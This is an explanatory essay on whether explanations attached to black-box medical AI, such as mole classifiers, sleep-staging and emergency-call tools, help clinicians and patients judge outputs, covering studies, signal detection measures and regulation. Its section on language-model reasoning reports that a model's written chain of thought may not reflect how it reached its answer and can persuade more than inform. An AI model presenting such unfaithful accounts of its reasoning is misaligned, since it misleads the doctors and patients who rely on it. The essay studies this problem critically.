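# Can explanations of black-box medical AI let clinicians or patients judge its decisions?

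## Black-box clinical algorithms and what it means to judge their output

A clinical algorithm is a computer program that takes in information about a patient and produces an output to act on, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. Some analyse heart traces, some analyse emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and members of the public can already photograph their own skin and get a suggested diagnosis from a search tool. Many of these programs reach their output in a way that nobody can follow, including the people who built them. Computer scientists have therefore developed methods that attach an explanation to each output, a field called explainable AI. Doctors, philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether such an explanation lets its reader tell a good output from a bad one, partly because they mean different things by "explanation" and by "good".

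### From photograph to label

One example is a model that labels a photographed mole as either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, built such a model and tested it with 623 people without medical training.

The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in the photograph as a long list of pixel colour values and outputs a single number, say 0.62, which the software displays as 62% confidence that the mole is a melanoma. If the number passes a cut-off, the software displays "melanoma". A training program adjusts the parameters until the function correctly labels as many as possible of a large set of photographs whose diagnoses doctors already know. (Xu and colleagues collected 8,686 photographs of melanomas and 24,746 of ordinary moles.) This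 procedure does not require the finished function to make sense to a person.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), reserve the term "black box" for functions that people cannot understand at an ordinary human level, because they have too many parameters or combine them in too complicated a way. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also includes functions that a company keeps secret, however simple they are. Publishing a simple secret formula lets people understand it, but publishing the millions of parameters of an image-recognition network does not help a doctor understand how it assessed a mole.

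The alternative is a readable model, one simple enough that its rule is the explanation. Much of the literature calls such models "interpretable". For example, dermatologists look for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours and a diameter greater than that of a pencil eraser. A model could give one point for each sign and report "melanoma" at three points or more. This score is invented and probably a poor one, but anybody can recalculate its result by hand and see which signs led to it. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, point out that such models stay readable only if their complexity and number of inputs are limited. Most readers could not follow a score with two hundred items. When the input is a photograph, somebody also has to decide whether the border is irregular. If a neural network makes that decision, readers can rework only the scoring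 that follows.

With a post-hoc explanation, the black box still produces the labels, and a separate method explains each label afterward, often using a simpler function that imitates the black box imperfectly. In a readable model, the explanation and the deciding function are the same thing, which is the distinction Babic and colleagues care most about. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if it seems sensible to whoever reads it. People easily confuse the two. The points score is automatically faithful. A post-hoc explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the person at the screen can normally check only whether it is plausible.

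Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Amann and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns one output and global if it concerns the whole model. For example, "The model called this mole a melanoma because of its lower left edge" is local, while "Across all moles, the border counts for more than the colour" is global. A developer or regulator might want to know the global explanation, but it helps a doctor much less with a particular mole, which may be an exception. The points score provides both kinds of explanation because the same rule applies to every mole. Tools that explain a black box's individual outputs give local explanations, and most of the argument about doctors and patients concerns these.

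### What the user sees

In the simplest version of Xu and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the photograph, the label and the model's confidence, with no explanation. Everything described below adds to this basic output.

A heat map colours the photograph to mark the regions that most influenced the output. In *SmartSkin-XAI*, a skin-cancer system with heat maps, red marks the most important areas, yellow and green mark less important ones, and blue marks those that hardly mattered. For the mole, a user might see a red patch on the lower left edge fading into blue on the surrounding skin. The map doesn't show what about that edge mattered. Rudin objects that knowing which part of an image a network relies on doesn't tell the user what the network does with that part. A ragged edge and a smooth one can both come out red. Heat maps and other image-based explanations are still the usual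 choice for skin. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found them in 17 of 26 papers on skin-cancer tools that include explanations.

A feature attribution lists input values with the amount each is said to have added to or taken from the output. It suits models that take in named quantities better than models that take in pixels. For a version of the mole model that receives measurements and the patient's age, the screen might start from 20% for an average mole, then show an irregular border at +25 points, a diameter of 7 mm at +15, three colours at +10 and an age of 31 at −8, which makes 62%. These figures are made up, but real ones look much like this. If the attribution is faithful, the "+25" is the amount the irregular border added to the model's output. It does not mean that an irregular border raises anyone's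 risk of cancer by 25 points, and Amann and colleagues warn that clinicians may wrongly take such associations for causes.

Another approach is to show similar past cases. Xu and colleagues showed participants three photographs from the training set that resembled the mole and had the label the model predicted. People can compare pictures without knowing any statistics. However, three melanomas beside the mole look like strong evidence, and a user who sees only cases with the predicted label doesn't learn how many nearly identical moles were harmless.

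A counterfactual describes what would have changed the answer, such as "if the border had been even, the label would have been harmless". It could also be an edited photograph with the border smoothed out. Amann and colleagues note that counterfactuals are easy to understand because people often explain things to each other by contrast, but that useful ones are hard to find in practice. For example, "if the mole had measured 6.9 mm instead of 7, the label would have been harmless" might be true of the model but help no one.

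Written explanations give reasons in ordinary language. In the mole experiment, they were short bullet points modelled on the criteria that dermatologists teach. When the diagnostic model labelled a harmless but odd-looking mole as melanoma, one of the reasons the user read was "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A language model that had taken no part in the diagnosis wrote this after receiving the photograph, the label and an instruction to explain the diagnosis.

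Some displays mix these types. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, by Chanda and colleagues (2024), describes a system that names the criteria dermatologists use and marks where each one appears on the mole, giving the user both a reason and a location. Researchers have built far more of these displays than they have tested on people. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review of skin examination under magnification, cites a count of 37 studies that applied explanation methods to skin-cancer images, of which three measured how the explanations affected human performance or confidence.

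### Correct, well grounded, reliable

One way to judge the label "melanoma" is to ask whether it is correct, that is, whether the mole is a melanoma. A biopsy can settle that, but there is no biopsy yet when the decision is made.

The question may instead be whether the model's grounds are sound, meaning that it used features that bear on the disease. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, another 2026 review, gives examples for skin lesions, including their border, asymmetry, pigment network and variation in colour. If doctors tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them, rulers will appear more often in the training photographs of melanomas, and the training program may well settle on parameters that respond to rulers. A cue like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it, is called a shortcut.

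The question may instead be whether the system is reliable, meaning right often enough over many patients. Developers check this through validation, which measures performance on patients the model was not trained on. Validation doesn't require an explanation of the model's decisions. It produces a figure, such as 85%, that is the same for every mole unless the developers break it down by type of patient.

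A correct label, good grounds and a reliable model don't guarantee one another. A model that responds to rulers in the image may still label a given mole correctly. Some harmless moles have irregular borders, so a model with good grounds will still get some of them wrong. Whether a model is reliable overall also doesn't determine whether it is right in a given case. Yet authors easily confuse these senses. *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* (2025) compared a melanoma model's heat maps for one benign and one malignant lesion, found that the model seemed to concentrate on the border as a dermatologist would, and concluded that this gave it "more reliability". Two heat maps can't show that a model is more reliable, and at most suggest something about its grounds in those two cases. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* denies even that a heat map proves the grounds clinically valid,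 although it may expose a model that attends to the background.

An explanation is supposed to help a doctor at the bedside judge the model's reasons for a particular label, and from those reasons decide whether to believe it. This works only if the explanation accurately reflects the model's reasons, the doctor can recognise bad reasons, and bad reasons accompany wrong labels often enough to be worth acting on.

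### Relying on advice

Nobody using the AI knows at the time whether its label is correct, so researchers look at what people do with the label and compare that with the truth afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. In practice, this means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, such as removing a harmless mole because the AI labelled it "melanoma". Underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

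Underreliance gets less attention but can be just as harmful. Amann and colleagues describe a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when the patient seems to be in cardiac arrest. On its own, the system recognised cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts recognised cardiac arrest no better than those who did not, because they rarely acted adequately on the alerts.

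Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence. This tendency is only one cause of overreliance, which is an outcome that researchers can count. In Xu and colleagues' study, lay participants judged 69.7% of the moles correctly unaided, and the researchers had arranged for the model to be right on 10 of every 12. A participant who knew both figures and followed the model every time would be acting sensibly, but would also accept all its mistakes. It is debatable whether this is a bias, but it is not appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that users who do well by going along with an accurate system are merely complying with it.

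### A hundred moles

A rise in average accuracy does not show that people are judging the AI's output any better. Suppose the AI gives each of 100 moles one of two possible labels and gets 80 right. A user who rejects a wrong label ends up with the correct one.

Without explanations, users accept 70% of the 80 right labels and 50% of the 20 wrong ones. They get 56 correct answers by accepting right labels and 10 by rejecting wrong ones, for a total of 66. With explanations, they accept 84% of the right labels and 68% of the wrong ones, so they get 67.2 and 6.4 correct answers, for a total of 73.6. The explanations have made users more willing to accept any label, right or wrong. They now accept 13.6 wrong labels instead of 10, and their total rises only because right labels are four times as common as wrong ones. A study that reported only the totals would show the gain of nearly eight points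 but not the increase in wrong labels accepted.

Their ability to tell right advice from wrong has not changed. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, measures this ability with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"). In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to people who check AI outputs. In this model, each piece of advice seems more or less believable to the user. Right advice tends to seem more believable than wrong advice, but with a good deal of overlap. d′ is the distance between the average believability of right advice and that of wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the user can't tell right advice from wrong. At 0.5, a user who saw one right label and one wrong label side by side would pick the right one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

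In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) calculate d′ as Z(H) − Z(F), where H is the share of right advice that users accept, F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. This gives 0.52 (0.524 − 0) without explanations and 0.53 (0.994 − 0.468) with them. A separate measure, c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], represents how believable advice must seem before users accept it. With explanations, c falls from −0.26 to −0.73, which means users accept advice more readily. Nearly all of the explanations' effect is therefore on c.

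| Users | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 | 10 | 66 | 0.52 |
| With explanations | 67.2 | 13.6 | 73.6 | 0.53 |
| Accept 90% of labels at random | 72 | 18 | 74 | 0 |
| With explanations that improve judgement | 67.2 | 6 | 81.2 | 1.52 |

Users who accept 90% of labels at random, without looking at the mole, do better than users who see explanations. Only the users in the last row do better than the AI alone.

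The gain also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right on only half the moles, perhaps because the patients differ from those in the training photographs, the same users get 60 right without explanations and 58 with them. Explanations make users readier to agree with the AI, which lowers their scores when the AI is right less than about 56% of the time.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the same two things in a different formal language: how often people follow the AI, and how well they tell cases apart. Nor is the pattern only a possibility on paper. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the authors of the mole study, told MIT News that non-experts did better with AI "because they are more reliant on the models", according to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Equal accuracy can conceal a shift as well. Benk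 and Miller had 290 people judge word puzzles under five designs and found no significant difference in accuracy, yet people who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes. (Their d′ concerns the puzzle itself, not whether the advice was right.)

A high d′ does not by itself show that a user judged the AI's advice, because "accepting" in the hundred moles means only that the final answer matches the AI's. A user who ignored the AI and got 70% of moles right on her own would match 70% of its right labels and 30% of its wrong ones. Her d′ would be 1.05, though she had judged none of the advice. To avoid this, some researchers collect an answer before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only where a user drops a correct first answer for wrong advice, and argues that reliance cannot be inferred where the first answer and the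 advice agree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) also look only at disagreements in *Beyond AI advice*. Across ten datasets, four of them medical, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 by the formula above.

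## The case that users need the AI's reasons

A doctor who gets a second opinion from a colleague can ask for the reasons behind it. Scientific American's opinion article *The Question Medical AI Can’t Answer* objects that modern medical AI can rarely give reasons, although a program from the early 1970s could. The physician and computer scientist Edward Shortliffe developed that program, MYCIN, to prescribe antibiotics in intensive care, and it backtracked through its calculations to show how it had arrived at an answer. People who hold that users need the AI's reasons want medical AI to have this ability again, and they don't think high accuracy makes up for its absence.

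Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) take a strong version of this position in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, calling explainability an ethical prerequisite for systems that support critical medical decisions. They accept performance alone only where nobody can provide an explanation. They argue that somebody must decide whether to believe the system's output and then be able to defend that decision to the patient.

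### When the doctor and the model disagree

Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and the model labels it a melanoma. She can't tell from the model's overall accuracy which of them is wrong in this case. Always deferring to the model, or never doing so, would make one of the two opinions useless. With an explanation, she can check what the label was based on. She can discount it if it came from a ruler at the edge of the photograph, or look again if it came from a patch of colour she had overlooked. Amann and colleagues stress that explanations can settle a disagreement whether the clinician or the model is wrong.

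Amann and colleagues give the example of a model from Mount Sinai hospital that separated high-risk from lower-risk patients very well on X-rays but performed far worse outside the hospital. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive-care patients. An explanation that pointed to traces of the machine would have revealed this. Such errors are systematic, meaning that one cause produces the same mistake in many patients. Amann and colleagues concede that explanations will mostly not help with random errors, which come from noise or recording mistakes in the data. That leaves systematic errors, but careful validation in several hospitals should expose many of those too. The better a developer has validated a model, the fewer errors an explanation may help to find.

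One objection is that doctors already act on blood tests without an explanation of the individual result. Amann and colleagues answer that doctors do know, in general, which chemical reactions produce such results. A ranking of the inputs that matter most to an AI model is a comparable global explanation. Unlike a blood test, the AI can usually also provide a local explanation of the individual result, which a doctor can check for signs of a false prediction. This is a good argument for using local explanations if they are sound, but a weaker one for the claim that doctors need them, since doctors use blood tests without them.

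Amann and colleagues also worry about what doctors will do if they can't check the AI's decisions. They draw on Grote and a co-author, who argue that doctors have too little reason to defer to a black box but may do so anyway, because following it protects them from blame. A doctor who defers for that reason is still formally in charge but has stopped exercising judgement.

### Answering for the decision

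In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023), Sune Holm (not the Søren Holm discussed below) bases the argument on responsibility instead. He defends what he calls the Explanation View, that a clinician is justified in using a black box's output only if she has a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced it. The rival view is that it is enough to validate the model to the standard applied to drugs and devices.

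Holm borrows a case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. A black-box model ranks the treatment options for a woman with breast cancer, putting removal of both breasts first, and lists the expected side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate, but not why it predicts a better outcome from this operation than from the alternatives. Under shared decision-making, the widely held ideal that doctor and patient deliberate together on the same information, the patient would want to discuss exactly those reasons. Holm thinks the doctor may well have good reason to believe the model but lacks the information needed for that discussion.

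Holm's claim is narrower than it first appears, because it bases the need for explanations on the ideal of shared decision-making. He accepts that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a model because it is accurate and reliable. An alert that a caller is describing a cardiac arrest might be such a case, since nobody will deliberate with the patient. He also points out that a model's output alone can never settle what to do, because the right treatment depends on what the patient values. That seems true, but it applies equally to an output with an excellent explanation.

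### What patients need to know

Patients usually have to consent to their care, and consent means little if they don't understand what they are agreeing to. Amann and colleagues compare the use of AI to an MRI scan, where the patient doesn't need every detail but does need to know the core principles and the risks. They think a doctor should at least be able to say what the system takes in, what it does, what it produces, and how it learned from examples. A doctor could say most of this about any black box without a heat map or feature attribution.

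Their more demanding argument concerns values. A model built to maximise survival may recommend a treatment that a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering would refuse. To notice the mismatch, the patient has to learn what the model prioritises, with the doctor's help. They add that a patient who later discovers that a recommendation came from an unexplained system may ask for reasons the doctor can't give, and could lose trust in the doctor as a result.

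Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, take the patient's side more thoroughly. They start from the philosopher John Passmore's observation that "all men are mortal" does not explain Jones's death to an adult who asks why he died, because the adult already knew it. What counts as an explanation depends on what puzzles the person asking, so they list questions that a patient might reasonably ask a doctor who has used AI. Why do you think I have this disease? What alternatives did you consider? What did the AI advise, and why did you follow it? How good is the AI? Who developed it, and do they have a conflict of interest? Has anybody tested it on people like me?

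They trace such questions to different kinds of puzzlement. A patient facing a serious decision may want to know how certain the diagnosis is, so she needs to hear how accurate the AI's advice is and why the doctor relied on it. A patient who expected a different diagnosis, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms received it, needs to know why the evidence rules it out. Explanation tools often don't give her this, because they may indicate why the model chose one label without showing why it rejected the others. A patient who suspects that something has gone wrong needs to know why the process is sound, and the answer could involve anything from the company's commercial interests to the staff's training.

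A feature attribution answers few of these questions. Ploug and Holm go further and say that most current tools describe only how the model treats a condition in general. That is too sweeping, since a heat map explains a single image, but they identify a real problem with general explanations. If a patient hears that a certain test result is important to the model, and she knows she has never had that test, the explanation doesn't help her and gives her a new reason for doubt.

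A patient who thinks a diagnosis is wrong and could harm her needs an effective way to contest it. Ploug and Holm argue that explanation tools will rarely give her grounds to do so, because her doubt usually concerns her own case rather than how the model works. In some cases she may need a right to a second opinion. They support the demand for reasons but doubt that current explainable AI can meet it.

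### What practitioners ask for

Many clinicians tell researchers that they want explanations, and they often say what for. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten technicians who read overnight recordings of brain activity and assign a sleep stage to every 30 seconds. Eight of the ten had used software that does this automatically, and they preferred to ignore it. Some deleted its predictions and scored the whole night themselves. Five of the ten named the lack of explanation as the main barrier besides inaccuracy. Eight wanted explanations in terms of the wave patterns in their scoring manual, so that they could check whether the software had used the right ones. They said that without such explanations, reviewing a prediction meant doing the work again from scratch.

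An explanation could be worth having because it makes checking quicker, even if it changes few answers. The philosophical versions of the argument tend to miss this practical point. Hwang and colleagues built the explanations the technicians had asked for, with boxes around the detected patterns, and tested them on the nine technicians who had not helped to design them. They scored accuracy out of 100, counting each sleep stage equally. Technicians averaged 61.3 with explanations and 60.2 with the same AI's predictions alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The four with less than five years' experience went from 56.8 to 60.6, a difference at the border of statistical significance. It is therefore unclear whether the explanations the technicians asked for made them more accurate.

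The wish for explanations extends beyond sleep laboratories. Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, combined 44 interview and focus-group studies of clinicians, patients, researchers and health-care leaders. Explanations mattered most to participants when the AI's result differed from the clinician's own. One doctor, faced with such a result, asked, "How is it coming up with this … How does it know?"

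Some participants, however, valued evidence from trials and validation more than explanations, and one clinician said of their own profession, "We work in a complete black box; they don't question us". Many of the studies asked about hypothetical systems, so they record what people expect to need. Many participants in the synthesis also judged an AI's credibility by how often it agreed with clinicians. A doctor who asks for reasons only when the AI disagrees with her may want to find out who is right or may want grounds to dismiss the AI, and it is hard to tell which from the interviews.

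The lack of reasons may have done harm in Copenhagen, where dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the AI's cardiac-arrest alerts. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann and colleagues report that the system did not indicate which part of the call had triggered an alert or how confident it was, so dispatchers could not easily judge whether to believe it. They suspect this contributed to a lack of trust. But the system also raised many false alarms, which would make anyone wary, and the trial did not include a version with explanations.

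### How the law adopts the position

American law contains something close to this position. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the developer intends it to let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it currently interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), a final but non-binding guidance document.

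The FDA uses "basis" to mean much more than a heat map, and in some respects less. It recommends that the developer state the software's purpose, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works in general, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether those results apply to her own patients. For the individual patient, it recommends that the software flag such things as missing or unexpected input values, and it thinks it helps if the doctor can see how the logic applied to that case. The agency asks for this however complex the software is, and even if the algorithm is a trade secret. Much of this information is evidence about reliability, which a developer could supply for a black box without explaining any of its outputs.

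The exemption is also narrow. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, and the guidance names dermatology images, so the mole model would remain a device however good its explanations were. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify either. The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, reasoning that the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything and that automation bias grows under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. Software that fails these tests stays under the FDA's oversight as a device but is not barred from the market.

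The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Ploug and Holm expect this class to include most or all AI in health care. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the hospitals and professionals who use them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that systems be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to automation bias. Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation.

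If a decision based on a high-risk system's output has a serious adverse effect on someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask whoever used the system to explain what part it played and the main elements of the decision. This is closer to what Ploug and Holm's patients want than a feature attribution is. But in the Act as adopted, the right covers only a listed set of uses, which includes sorting emergency calls, triaging emergency patients and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for health services. An ordinary diagnostic device such as the mole model falls outside Article 86 because it is classed as high-risk under the law on medical devices, not through that list. None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law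 Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What the argument has to assume

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful to the model. Reasons the model never used can't settle a dermatologist's disagreement with it, and sceptics reply that post-hoc explanations often give her such reasons while making her more confident. Holm answers that a simplified account of a black box might still help people understand it, just as the ideal gas law helps them understand real gases although it describes a gas that doesn't exist. He admits that explanation methods have yet to meet the standard of well-tested scientific models. Ploug and Holm observe that the patient is a further step away from the model, because the tool simplifies the model and the doctor then simplifies the tool's account.

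Using explanations to catch errors also requires that wrong answers come with bad reasons. Hwang and colleagues state that they assumed this, expecting the explanation to look wrong wherever the AI had misread a stretch of sleep. But the explanation for a wrong answer can look sensible. Suppose again that a model labels 80 of 100 moles correctly, and that it based 15 of its labels on rulers, 10 of them right and 5 wrong. Faithful explanations would show that it relied on rulers in all 15 cases. A user who switched to the opposite label each time would correct 5 mistakes and make 10 new ones, leaving 75 correct answers instead of 80. She gains only if she examines those 15 moles herself and gets more than 10 of them right. The model's other 15 mistakes would come with reasons that look sensible.

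Finally, the user has to be able to assess the reasons. The sleep technicians were well placed to do this because they had the recording and a manual that lists which patterns count. A doctor looking at a risk score calculated from a hundred items in a patient's record has no such manual, and Amann and colleagues themselves say that physicians will rarely have time to work out in depth why they and the system disagree. The argument from consent requires less of the user. A patient who wants to know whether a model gives survival more weight than comfort needs a true answer, but she doesn't have to detect errors in the model's output.

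## The case that explanations give false assurance

A doctor who reads a sensible-looking explanation may grow more confident in a model's output without getting better at telling whether it is right. Sceptics think this is a serious risk with current explanation tools. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that these tools are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias people expect, at least for decisions about individual patients. They oppose requiring clinical models to be explainable and would rather have developers validate them rigorously.

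Marzyeh Ghassemi, who also worked on the mole study, said in a 2020 talk that explanations can help people audit a model for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. But she worries that doctors will treat an explanation as a reason to believe a particular output.

### How readers supply the missing reason

Rudin complained that heat maps show which region mattered but not what the network did with it. Readers tend to supply the missing explanation themselves. A dermatologist who sees red on the lower left edge of a mole knows that ragged edges suggest melanoma, so she may well conclude that the model responded to a ragged edge. It may instead have responded to the contrast between dark mole and pale skin, or to a hair lying across the border, and the map could look the same in all three cases. She would then be crediting the model with medical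 reasoning that came from her own training.

*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* describes earlier findings that many heat-map methods produce maps that don't depend on what the model has learned and often just trace the edges in the photograph. Because a lesion's border matters in diagnosing melanoma, such a map can be mistaken for expert reasoning. How often this happens seems to depend on the method, since most of the techniques tested in the paper failed to pick out the border at all.

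*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, calls the general problem an "illusion of interpretability" and describes it as most dangerous when a heat map agrees with the doctor's intuition. The review also criticizes heat maps for often highlighting surgical staples and pen marks. That seems unfair if the model really did rely on the pen marks, because the map then correctly shows what the model used and gives the doctor a reason to doubt the output, which she lacks when the map agrees with her.

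Babic and colleagues say post-hoc explanations give the reader "ersatz understanding". These explanations often come from a simpler function that only imitates the black box. Suppose a black box labels moles by whether there is a ruler in the photograph, and the simpler function can use only asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Doctors tend to put rulers beside irregular moles, so the border predicts the black box's labels quite well. The simpler function might reproduce 95 of every 100 labels and still be wrong every time about the reason, giving the border as the reason instead of the ruler. After reading the explanation, the doctor still doesn't know how the black box works, but she now thinks she does.

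Researchers can test how often real tools go wrong in this way. Defenders of post-hoc explanations dispute how much these failures matter. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that such explanations can have value even if they do not replicate the model's exact reasoning.

Babic and colleagues add that the explanations may not be robust, meaning that similar inputs sometimes get different explanations. Changing a few pixels can be enough to produce a very different one. For two photographs of the same mole, taken a second apart, the map might show red on the border in one and red in the centre in the other. They say that a doctor would naturally question such a system. But she would have to see both maps to notice the problem, and in an ordinary consultation she takes one photograph and sees one map.

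The clinician also interprets the explanation in light of what she knows about the patient. People like to join facts into a story, and Babic and colleagues think users will combine explanations with what they already believe in ways that mislead them. If the patient has mentioned bad sunburns as a child, an explanation that marks part of the mole in red can seem to fit that history, whatever produced the marking.

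### Mistakes and selected reasons

Advocates also expect explanations to help investigators work out how a mistake happened and who was responsible. Babic and colleagues accept this for readable models, where an investigator can rework the calculation. But a post-hoc explanation is only an approximation, so it can mislead the investigator. A modern product may also contain several black boxes, perhaps one that finds a mole in a photograph and another that classifies it, and the investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

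This objection seems weaker than the one about doctors in the clinic. Babic and colleagues grant that rough approximations can help researchers by suggesting hypotheses to test. An investigator can use them in much the same way. If an explanation suggests that a ruler caused the mistake, she can edit the ruler out of the photograph and run the model again.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that a single output usually has several correct explanations, and somebody has to choose which to show. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that the loan would have been approved with a higher income, a longer time in the job and a smaller sum. The bank leaves out that it would also have been approved if the applicant were male. The maker of the mole model could likewise report that an even border would have changed the label, and leave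 out that removing the ruler would have changed it too. Both statements are true, but a doctor who reads only the one about the border gets a false picture of the model.

Martens and colleagues list many other ways explanations can go wrong, some of which have little to do with judging an output, such as leaking personal data from the training set. For a doctor, the most important is probably following flawed advice because the explanation fits her own view of medicine even though the model does not. Hindsight can make this worse, since people who have just read an explanation may feel they could have predicted the answer themselves. Doctors may also make the opposite error, using an explanation they find confusing as an excuse to ignore good advice they didn't like anyway.

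In another of their examples, a judge rejects a plea agreement after reading that a defendant's criminal record and unstable employment were the most important factors in a prediction of reoffending, even though the model had predicted a low risk. A doctor could make the same mistake with a feature attribution, by removing a mole because "irregular border, +25 points" tops the list when the total is only 12%. These cases are hypothetical, so they show that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

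### Reasoning written by language models

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they give their final answer. Unlike the explanations discussed so far, this text comes before the answer and can affect it, because the model uses it as input. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) accept that chains of thought can make answers more accurate, but they object to showing them to users as explanations.

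Part of their objection is that the text may not correspond to the process that produced the answer, though researchers disagree about this. Users often don't see the full text, and may see only a summary by a smaller model or a status label such as "analysing".

The rest of the objection is psychological. A sentence like "I first assumed an infection, but on reconsidering the evidence I revised that" sounds like a person thinking, so readers come to treat the program as capable of judgement. Lack and colleagues don't think this is enough to make anyone defer to it, since other people can think too and we wouldn't trust most of them to calculate a drug dose. Readers defer when they also believe that the program knows better than they do, and many already think of computers as precise and objective. A doctor who believes both things may let the program's view replace her own weighing of the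 evidence, instead of treating it as one more thing to consider. Lack and colleagues say that such reasoning from a program is "better described as persuasion".

Lack and colleagues support this with research by Yifan Ding and colleagues, in which readers trusted language models' answers more when they included citations, even random ones. They also describe an earlier study of clinicians in which many participants failed to notice that explanations conflicted. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants said that "the model must know something I don't". These participants noticed the contradiction but took it as a sign of superior knowledge, which weakens the hope that doctors will use strange explanations to catch errors. Still, Lack and colleagues concede that the evidence about everyday use is largely anecdotal.

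They conclude that people should actively discourage asking models for reasons. Doctors would then lose a way to catch some errors, because written reasons often contain statements about the patient that a doctor can check. If the text gives the wrong age or mentions a symptom the patient never had, that is useful to know regardless of how the model works. But the conclusion may be wrong even when the statements are true. A mole can be asymmetrical, as a written reason claims, and still be harmless.

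### A faithful explanation of a wrong output

Lack and colleagues point out that an explanation can be faithful to an output that is wrong, so better explanation methods would not be enough even if they one day removed the problem of unfaithfulness. If a model labels a harmless mole as melanoma because of its irregular border, a faithful explanation gives the doctor a good medical reason to accept the wrong label.

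An explanation can look sensible or odd whether the output is right or wrong. A model may correctly label a melanoma because of its ragged border, and that explanation looks sensible. It may wrongly label a harmless mole as melanoma because of a ruler in the image, and that explanation looks odd. Advocates of explanations have this second case in mind. But the model may also label a harmless mole as melanoma because of its irregular border, and then the explanation gives false assurance because it looks sensible although the output is wrong. The model may also label a real melanoma correctly because of a ruler, or because of a pattern that no textbook mentions, and then the odd explanation raises a false alarm.

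A post on a BMJ blog discusses a second program that would produce a medical justification for each output. The idea is that trained doctors recognise a bad justification and can take it as evidence of a mistake. The post raises the same concern about false alarms, because medical knowledge is incomplete and the best decision for a patient will sometimes have no justification that a doctor today would find plausible.

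How much a doctor can learn from an explanation depends on how often right and wrong outputs come with explanations that look odd. In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The explanation looks odd for 40 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the 900 right ones.

| | Explanation looks sensible | Explanation looks odd | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 810 | 90 | 900 |
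| Wrong outputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Chance that the output is wrong | 7% | 31% | 10% |

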